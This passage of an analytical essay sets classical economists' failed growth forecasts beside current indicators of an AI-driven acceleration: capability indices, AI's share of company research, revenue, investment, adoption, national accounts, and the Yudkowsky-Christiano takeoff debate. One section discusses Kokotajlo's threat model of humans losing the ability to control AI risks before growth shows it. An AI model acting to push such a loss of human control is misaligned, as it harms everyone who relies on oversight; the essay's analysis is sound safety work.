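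| A national debt that the country could pay off in a year or two | The debt of 1830 was roughly one year's government revenue by 1930, but the First World War had added a far larger one |

Macaulay was right about the general direction and quite close on population. His mistakes are what one would expect from someone who assumed that the newest technology of 1830, the steam railway, would be applied to everything.

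He asked readers to imagine telling Parliament in 1720, just after a financial crash, that a century later London would be twice as large, stagecoaches would run to York in twenty-four hours and ships would sail without wind. Nobody would have believed it, yet it came true. He then listed the people who had wrongly predicted since 1640 that taxes or debt would ruin the country, and asked why anyone should expect decline "when we see nothing but improvement behind us".

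The record of failed predictions was evidence against Southey. It fits Broadberry's finding that Britain had kept its earlier gains, and what Smith said about the pamphleteers of his own day. But it was evidence only against decline, and did not show that growth would continue at a new, faster rate, or why it should.

Macaulay also argued from the records of deaths that people were living longer, and he said that machinery had made goods cheap enough for the poor to buy things that Henry VIII could not have had at any price. These were good answers to Southey, but both could also have been true of a country whose living standards had risen and then levelled off.

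Macaulay greatly overestimated past growth. He thought that since the sixteenth century the population had grown tenfold and wealth a hundredfold, which would make the average person ten times as rich. Crafts and Mills's trend rates imply that output per head a little more than doubled between 1550 and 1830. If Macaulay had known the true trend since 1707 and extended it, he would have forecast a rise of about 31% by 1930. His forecast came closer to the truth partly because of this overestimate.

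Holland was the hardest case for Macaulay's argument, and he gave it only a few lines. He claimed to know of no country that was less prosperous after fifty years of peace and tolerable government than before, but he merely suspected that Holland was richer than when its navy sailed up the Thames in 1667. On Goldstone's figures, he may have been narrowly right about income per head, which rose by about 9% in the eighteenth century. But total output had stopped growing in the 1640s. Macaulay therefore had no better evidence than Ricardo on the central question of whether growth could stop in a well-run country. He assumed that past growth would continue, trusting in what he called the natural tendency of society to improvement.

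Southey's case was also less foolish than Macaulay made it sound. The gains from industry had reached most workers slowly, and if Clark is right that incomes around 1800 were no higher than four centuries earlier, nostalgia for the years before the Reformation had some basis. Southey was wrong to treat slow gains as a sign of coming ruin. But he was mainly asking whether ordinary people were better off, and in 1829 that was still hard to say.

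### Was it an error?

Wrigley thinks the classical economists had a good theory that stopped applying once Britain switched to coal. In *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of Wrigley's essays, the historian of economics Roger Backhouse argues that their forecasts describe what had happened in earlier periods of advance, notably in the Netherlands, even though they look dramatically wrong. Without the switch to mineral energy, he writes, Ricardo would have been right that land would hold back growth.

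The Dutch figures and Wrigley's energy estimates both support this. The argument is weaker on timing, because Britain already got most of its energy from coal when Ricardo was writing. It is fairer to say that they had a good theory of an economy that Britain was already leaving, and that the most important changes, such as cheap steam power, were still small.

North suggests that the break with the past may lie more in historians' analyses than in what happened. He says that population, towns and incomes were all growing before Smith was born, and that large factories and steam engines already existed. The number of farm workers was still rising, so farming did not look like it was declining. North imagines that an ancient Greek would have found much that was familiar in the England of 1750. He dates the real revolution to after 1850, when industry began to depend on science.

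Later estimates of growth support North better than those he had in 1981, because they show output per head rising late and gradually. His own chapter is less consistent, because it also says that average income more than doubled between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, that farming fell from about half of output to under a fifth, and that the classical economists "simply failed to understand the events". If the change was that large, historians did not invent it. North's explanation works well for Smith, less well for Ricardo, and poorly for Mill.

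Mokyr and McCloskey think the economists misjudged invention. Mokyr traces modern growth to a culture that put useful knowledge to practical use, and McCloskey traces it to a new respect for merchants and inventors. In both accounts, new ideas were the main source of growth, whereas Ricardo thought improvements only interrupted a decline that limited land made inevitable.

Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin*, offers evidence consistent with this view. He lists largely unrelated British techniques from before 1741, including the seed drill, coke smelting, Newcomen's steam pump, the flying shuttle, a new process for sulphuric acid and crucible steel. He adds that coal was plentiful in many parts of Europe and Asia, and that a single cause such as cheap fuel cannot also explain better pottery and roads. The inventions he lists were all at least thirty-five years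 old when Smith published, so Smith could have known that British inventiveness reached well beyond one or two trades.

But Goldstone also describes the booms that faded as broad bursts of invention. The Dutch had improved ships, fishing, brewing, farming and land drainage at about the same time. Britain was different because new inventions kept coming after the first ones had spread. Rotary steam engines followed cotton machinery, and then came railways. Nobody could have seen that in 1776, and it was only beginning to show in 1817. By 1848 it was fairly clear, so the criticism that the economists underrated invention applies mainly to Mill.

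Goldstone also warns against reasoning backwards from a known outcome. If growth had started in China, he says, historians would now explain how Europe's constant wars had ruined its chances. The same caution applies to judging the economists. If British growth had faded in the 1850s, Mill would look far-sighted and Macaulay would seem to have been carried away by a boom.

The economists can still be criticised for their certainty. A forecaster who gave growth a 5% chance of lasting would have moved towards Macaulay's view as the railways spread. Ricardo and Mill instead treated the end of growth as inevitable. In the odds calculation, that is a starting chance of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

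## What current measurements could show of an AI-driven acceleration

Anyone watching for an AI takeoff today has far more data than Mill had in 1848. If AI did speed up growth, some measures should change well before others. AI systems would become more capable and do more of the work of building their successors. AI companies would sell more and spend more on computers, and other firms would adopt their systems. National output per hour of work would probably rise last.

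| Series | What it measures | Who produces it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | How well AI systems do on fixed sets of problems | Independent research groups | Days or weeks after a release |
| AI's share of research work | How much of an AI company's research its own systems do | The companies themselves | When a company chooses to publish |
| Company revenue | What customers pay for AI | The companies; auditors check the annual accounts | A month or two after each quarter, for listed companies |
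| Investment | Spending on data centres and chips | The companies, later government statisticians | With quarterly accounts; plans come a year or more ahead |
| Adoption | How many firms use AI, and what they gain | Statistical offices and academic surveys | After some months |
| National productivity | Output per hour of work | Government statisticians | A month or two after each quarter, with revisions for years |

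### Capability scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI systems into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily, by 14 or 15 points a year, so the index shows no further acceleration.

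More spending and ordinary research could explain that pace without any added contribution from AI systems improving themselves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used Epoch's data to estimate how the index responds to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They found that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute would then grow 12- to 15-fold a year and the index would rise 16 to 18 points, enough to account for the recent trend. This is only a rough check, because companies have published little about training compute since 2024.

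The index's units are also arbitrary, so a steady rise of 14 points a year does not mean that AI becomes more useful at a steady rate. The last few points before a system can do a whole job unaided may matter more than all the earlier ones.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

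METR calls its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. The best systems had reached that range by the spring of 2026, so the measure cannot distinguish a steady trend from a sharp acceleration after that.

### AI's share of research work

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

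These two findings are compatible. If the 26% took no staff time and everyone moved to the remaining 74%, the same staff would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. For the pace to double this way, AI would have to do half of all the work. Even a 35% gain is generous, because people spend time checking what Claude does, and much research has to wait for computers to finish experiments.

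Six weeks later, in November, Anthropic added a passage to its stock-market prospectus saying that, on internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This doesn't contradict the September finding, which was about progress already made. But the passage is in the list of risks to investors, where a company has good legal reasons to mention anything that might happen.

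Anthropic produces all these figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Outsiders can't check them. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists government visibility into automation inside AI companies as its first priority.

Other measures of the same thing disagree widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

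- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- In a trial on experienced programmers in early 2025, METR found that AI made them slower.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

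Lines of code and computing power measure how much AI the companies use. They say little about how much faster research goes as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to close this gap by asking how strong the feedback loop is. Better AI speeds up research, and the research makes better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration by itself if:

return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per unit of effective compute > 1

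The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last term is 6.5, from Epoch's data. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the actual gain on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The score of the company's best public model rose 16 points on the index over the same period, which makes the gain about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, the loop has a bit more than half the strength it would need for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out such an acceleration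 in the near future.

The result depends on inputs that nobody knows well. Their paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of training is included. The table applies their formula to both rates. A value above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 10× a year |
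|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination gives a value above 1, and it is probably too favourable, since research effort has also been growing faster than threefold lately. The evidence somewhat favours the view that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the more basic objection that existing tests measure only parts of the self-improvement loop and do not identify how much improvements in AI speed up later research.

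Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy pays for. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve very quickly at optimising code and at mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, with little effect on anything further down the list.

### Company revenue

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. A news report could lead with either the twelvefold rise or the slowdown. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in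 a year.

Revenue is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it shows that customers have paid, but it doesn't measure how much AI people use. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If competition drives prices down further, usage could rise steeply while revenue stalls, much as British exporters in the 1820s shipped far more cloth at a far lower price per yard. A company's revenue can also grow because it takes customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the industry's total.

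Most of the headline figures are unaudited:

- Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. US rules do require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, and those go up to 2025.
- A run rate is a recent month or so of sales multiplied up to a year, and companies define it differently. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports from the prospectus.
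- OpenAI has not listed its shares. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year in September 2026. An earlier press figure of about $5.7 billion for its first quarter, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* relays, is also unaudited.

When a company grows this fast, its annualised run rate is far higher than its recorded sales. Anthropic's run rate passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, but its recorded revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025 together was $5.0 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which takes the figure from the prospectus. Both figures are accurate, but anyone comparing AI with national output should use recorded revenue where it exists, because national accounts measure what firms sold over a period.

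### Investment

Investment shows what companies expect. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. That is about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

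A spending boom shows that investors believe in a technology, but investors have been wrong before. Some investors also sell to the companies they fund. Google and Amazon, for example, own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of the money they invest comes back to them as sales.

Investment can also raise measured growth before AI has made anyone more productive, because statisticians count spending on new buildings and machines as output in the year it happens. The extra $315 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 is about 1% of US output, assuming output of roughly $32 trillion a year. The net effect on growth is a good deal less than one percentage point, because statisticians subtract imports, which include many of the chips, and some of the data centres are in other countries. Still, a rise in US growth in 2026 could come entirely from building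 data centres, and it would stop if the building stopped.

### Adoption by firms

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of US firms reporting in a Census Bureau survey that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, with the question unchanged. That is fast for a new technology, but the increase is far smaller than a twelvefold rise in revenue.

The two figures differ because the survey counts firms, while revenue measures spending. More than 11,900 customers had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had twelve months before. Growth on this scale comes mostly from heavier use by firms that had already answered yes, so a yes-or-no survey does not measure it.

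Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year for each. Executives may not know what AI has done to their productivity, and a survey about the past three years mostly covers weaker systems than those of late 2026. Even so, the survey gives little support to the idea that an acceleration has already reached ordinary firms.

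### AI revenue as a share of national output

A change of growth regime would have to show up in national productivity, and AI's measured contribution to that is still small. The example of cotton suggests how long this could last. If cotton made up 2% of British output in the late eighteenth century, its growth added about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in total output.

The same arithmetic works for AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 0.21% of US output, up from about 0.02% a year earlier. At most, then, it added about 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth, already a little more than cotton. Adding the unconfirmed figure for OpenAI to Anthropic's run rate gives about $150 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of US output. (Other companies sell AI too, but few of them report it separately.)

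AI companies' revenue can overstate what they add to national output. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for Claude and sells no more insurance than before. The AI companies have produced $1 million more, but the insurer has bought $1 million more from suppliers, so its own contribution to output falls by the same amount and the total doesn't change. The total rises only if the insurer sells more, or if it produces the same amount with fewer people and the workers it no longer needs find other jobs. Consumer subscriptions and sales to foreigners count directly, although a household that pays for a chatbot may cancel something else.

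In the late twentieth century, US productivity growth typically differed from its trend by about 1.5 percentage points in any one year. If these differences do not cancel out, the level of output drifts from its old path by about 1.5 × √k percent after k years. For the extra output from AI to stand out at twice the size of that drift, its share of national output would have to reach 3% after one year, 4.2% after two, 5.2% after three and 6% after four.

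The table starts from a share of 0.5% in late 2026 and shows when the extra output would pass that mark.

| Yearly growth of AI's share | Share in late 2029 | Visible, if all the revenue adds to output | Visible, if half of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% | 2033 | 2035 |
| Doubling | 4% | 2030 | 2031 |
| Tripling | 13.5% | 2029 | 2029 |

If AI's share of US output kept growing almost fivefold a year, the annualised rate at which Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter, the acceleration would be visible by late 2028. But AI would by then make up more than a tenth of US output, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had already slowed to 47%, from 144% a quarter earlier.

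These dates are slightly optimistic because they assume that economists know what the old trend was and when it ended, and that first estimates need no revision. But they could also be too late. If firms gain far more output from AI than they pay for it, national output would rise by more than AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers get much more value from chatbots than the companies providing them earn, although national accounts mostly leave out that value.

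National accounts can't be used to distinguish slow from moderate AI growth until the 2030s. They could show a very fast takeoff within two or three years, but by then it would already be obvious from revenue figures.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Some forecasters date an AI takeoff by world output. By a common definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who suggested that an observer might have noticed faster growth around 1700, thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He asks when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he calls the point of no return.

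Kokotajlo argues that faster growth is a delayed effect of AI. Nobody has shown that the AI abilities needed to speed up the world economy are the same as those that would bring the point of no return, or that the two effects would follow after the same lag. To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Gaining political power might take less. He imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, which would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but could still guide a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, so the technology could exist without raising output.

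He notes that by 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still roughly on its old trend. He argues that if a takeoff follows the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, the decisive events may come before the growth.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. A critic replied that growth was already unusual by then in the countries doing the conquering. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, and world population growth had doubled. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. National or company figures would show a change sooner than world totals, and Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced country, or the share prices of AI companies, would be better guides.

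Kokotajlo's main point still holds, because it doesn't depend on 1700. He claims only that the link between GDP and danger is loose, and that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. Current figures don't contradict this. He would instead judge a takeoff by whether there are warning accidents, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether people are alarmed, whether several groups hold the best technology and how strange the world has become. These are much harder to measure than GDP, and he admits that his approach has no precise criteria, so two observers could disagree about the same year.

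His case is also about risk. Someone who wants to know whether output per head has moved to a new growth regime eventually has to look at output data, however late the data arrive.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked in the national accounts for early signs of a singularity, which he defines as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year (Nordhaus 2017, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*; journal version Nordhaus 2021). He points out that the price of computers had roughly halved every year since 1940 without transforming growth, because the economy also needs labour, energy and materials.

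In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs, which measures how easily producers can swap one for the other as their prices change. If it is below 1, the other inputs become the bottleneck and better computers matter less and less. If it is above 1, producers keep moving towards information capital, which can itself produce more information capital, so growth speeds up without limit. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

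Six tests follow from the model, and he applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result | Singularity by simple extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 | No date |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | No date |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital is rising faster and faster relative to output | Negative | No date |
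| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | More than a century away |
| Productivity is rising in other industries because statisticians miss better technology | Negative | No date |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% in about 85 years, which gives the date of 2100.

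Later evidence has not changed most of these findings. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden estimated that trend growth in output per hour was close to 1% in 2022, so the productivity test was still negative then. Labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, which counts against an acceleration in capital's share. The clearest change is in information capital, whose share of all capital must be rising faster than Nordhaus projected because of the sums companies now spend on data centres.

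A good objection to Nordhaus's method is that he drew straight lines through slow-moving figures to date a process that his own model describes as slow for decades and then explosive. Critics have made the same point about aggregate data in general. If AI starts to improve itself only after it passes some threshold, figures from before the threshold contain no sign of it. The least reliable part of the method is the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus writes has no reason to stay constant over time. It depends on what machines can do, and a computer of 2015 could replace a person in far fewer tasks than one of 2026, so an estimate from old data can't show what a new kind of machine will replace.

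Nordhaus's tests are still useful because, unlike benchmarks, they specify what a takeoff would have to look like in the economy as a whole. Anyone who claims that one is under way therefore has to explain why productivity and capital's share have not moved.

### If AI replaces labour

The British record suggests which of these figures to watch. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found that Britain's economy became less dependent on land after 1760. One sign of this is that rents hardly rose, although population grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, which should have made land scarce. Labour may now limit growth as land did then. If AI could do most work, the economy could grow without more workers.

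A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let α measure how strongly output depends on labour, suppose that the number of workers is constant, and suppose that technical progress raises output by a% a year. Output also grows because people invest in more capital, which contributes (1 − α) times the growth of capital. Once capital and output grow at the same rate g:

g = a + (1 − α) × g, so g = a/α

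If technical progress is 1% a year and α is 0.6, roughly labour's share of US income today, output grows by 1.7% a year. With the same progress, growth is 3.3% if α falls to 0.3 and 10% if it falls to 0.1. Growth therefore rises little as α first declines, and much more as it declines further.

For that to happen, AI would have to become most of the economy and need hardly any labour. The second condition applies to AI's whole supply chain, including designing and making chips, building data centres and generating electricity. Nobody seems to have estimated how much labour that chain uses, or whether the amount is falling. This would be one of the more useful estimates economists could make now, because it doesn't require a guess about future AI.

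Current data are weak evidence for or against an AI-driven acceleration. AI revenue is growing fast, but from half a percent of output, and labour's share of income has been steady in the 2020s, so there is no sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Unlike land, labour also has thousands of uses. If AI made some goods almost free, people might spend more on health care and other services where they want a human, and those services would then hold back overall growth. Nordhaus found a weak tendency of this kind in US consumer spending since 1929, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

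Labour's share of income is also an imperfect signal of an acceleration. It would fall at about the same time as growth sped up, so it would give little warning, and it can fall for other reasons. In the United States it declined by about half a percentage point a year between 2000 and 2015, yet Goto and colleagues estimate that trend growth in output per hour slowed after 2000.

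## Whether people would agree that an AI takeoff was under way

Even if every indicator that economists and AI researchers now follow turned upward, people could still disagree about what the figures meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about this before there was much to measure. Yudkowsky thought no sign would convince everybody, while Christiano expected changes so large that few people would need convincing.

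### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can. Some researchers had argued that work on making AGI safe could wait until AGI was close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that they would not know when it was close.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% responded to the smoke. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% responded. Yudkowsky thinks each student checked how the others were reacting, while the others were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm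 is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people don't feel foolish for leaving when one sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

He thought nothing could do this for AGI, partly because experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he ran one three years later. Only people inside the leading project know how close it is, and outsiders tend to judge by what they know how to do. Achievements are also ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for computers than they had thought.

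Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had thought much about it. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, which gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation within 121 years. When the survey asked other researchers about every task instead, the forecast fell to 44 years. A reader of the essay suggested a kinder explanation for this 77-year gap. The researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have put the last one very late to be consistent.

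Another reader compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the one appears. If AGI depends on a few unpredictable insights, forecasts of the time remaining might not get any shorter as it approaches. But forecasts can shorten if people can partly observe progress. If AI does 1% of a company's research in one year and 26% in the next, the remaining distance has probably shrunk.

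The historical examples are also one-sided. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and engineers met it in 1969 because they knew roughly which parts were missing. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows which parts are missing for AGI. He is probably right, but his argument then depends more on the state of AI research than on the history of technology.

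### Christiano's visible upheaval

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, and would already change the world a great deal. He expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. In a passage quoted in a discussion of Eli Dourado's *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, Christiano reasoned that AI that could make the economy grow by 100% a year would follow AI that could make it grow by, say, 50%, probably by years. The most powerful systems would therefore appear when strange things were already happening and, in his words, "probably everyone is already freaking out".

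Even a "slow" takeoff, with output doubling in four years, would mean growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* adds that AI could have little effect on total output until it was almost ready to transform the economy. To see how much warning there might be, suppose that AI makes up 0.5% of world output and triples every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

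| Year | AI's share of output | Growth of total output in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 27% | 25% |
| 5 | 51% | 55% |
| 6 | 75% | 104% |

Output more than doubles in the four years between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, and it first doubles within a single year in year 6, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Someone who watched only output could mistake the first two years for an ordinary boom, and would then have about three years of obvious change before the first one-year doubling.

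If AI grew fivefold a year instead, total output would grow by 5%, 12%, 45% and then 148% in successive years. Output would more than double in the final year after rising by only 77% over the previous four, so this would count as a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at a constant rate. People would have a year or two to notice the takeoff.

Yudkowsky did not expect output to give even that much warning. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected world output to stay on its trend until the end, because old rules and habits hold back what new technology can do. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that approving and producing it took most of the time. He also thought that people can be alarmed without doing what one would hope, as in the response to Covid. A commenter in the *Heretical Thoughts on AI* discussion responded to the point about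 rules by arguing that a country might accept restrictions that slowed its growth a little, but not while its rivals grew by 20% or 30% a year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less than their debate suggests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky was wrong about who would speak up. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles against such worries until the end, and thought people would be afraid of looking foolish if they called AGI imminent. In September 2026 more than twenty people signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which warns governments that years of AI progress could soon be compressed into months. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists whose research helped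 to found modern AI, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and a co-founder of Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that those from companies signed in a personal capacity. With these people on record, ordinary researchers had little reason to be embarrassed about raising the subject.

He was right that respectable opinion would still be divided. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards automated AI research or progress that would slow and level off much earlier. They agreed that companies were using AI to build AI, but some saw the beginning of a feedback loop, while others compared it to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

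Toner and colleagues warn that more data may not settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how research works. If AI takes over half of the tasks in a research project and the project finishes only slightly sooner, one side will say that the remaining tasks will always be the bottleneck, and the other that AI will take them over next.

Still, nearly everyone at the workshop agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. This weakens the practical side of Yudkowsky's argument, because people can agree to prepare for an intelligence explosion without agreeing that one has begun.

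The September paper, the best-known warning of 2026, is more cautious than much of the coverage suggested and does not claim that a takeoff is under way. Its title is a question, and it calls the evidence preliminary. According to InfoCom, citing Axios, the paper acknowledges that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

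Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that month in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate with each other. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, though Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

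These men know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, but they also raise money on the promise that AI will change everything. A warning that AI is becoming extraordinarily powerful harms a company much less than a warning that it is not. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting in outside evaluators. That commitment is better evidence that they meant their warnings.

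The political replies are weak evidence of whether politicians thought AI was accelerating, because a president who believes that AI is about to transform the economy could refuse to slow it for that reason. Axios reported in mid-September that President Trump had rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls and outside auditors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay, Amodei worried more about speed, and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

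Other well-informed people denied that anything so dramatic was happening. In a September 2026 essay titled *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That same month, OpenAI said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in, which helps explain how both claims could be made about one company. People who count all completed tasks will see much more progress than those who count only the work done without help.

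The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, disputed whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper *Expansión*. He could be right even if AI progress was speeding up, because a system can fall short of AGI and still help to build its successor.

Christiano's forecast has hardly been tested, since nothing close to 19% growth has happened. But alarm has arrived before the upheaval he expected to cause it. By 2026 some of the leading people in AI were asking governments for emergency plans, while most executives surveyed still saw no effect on their own firms. Those alarmed are mostly people who work on AI or follow it closely, so his "everyone" does not describe them very well.

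### Insiders and forecasters

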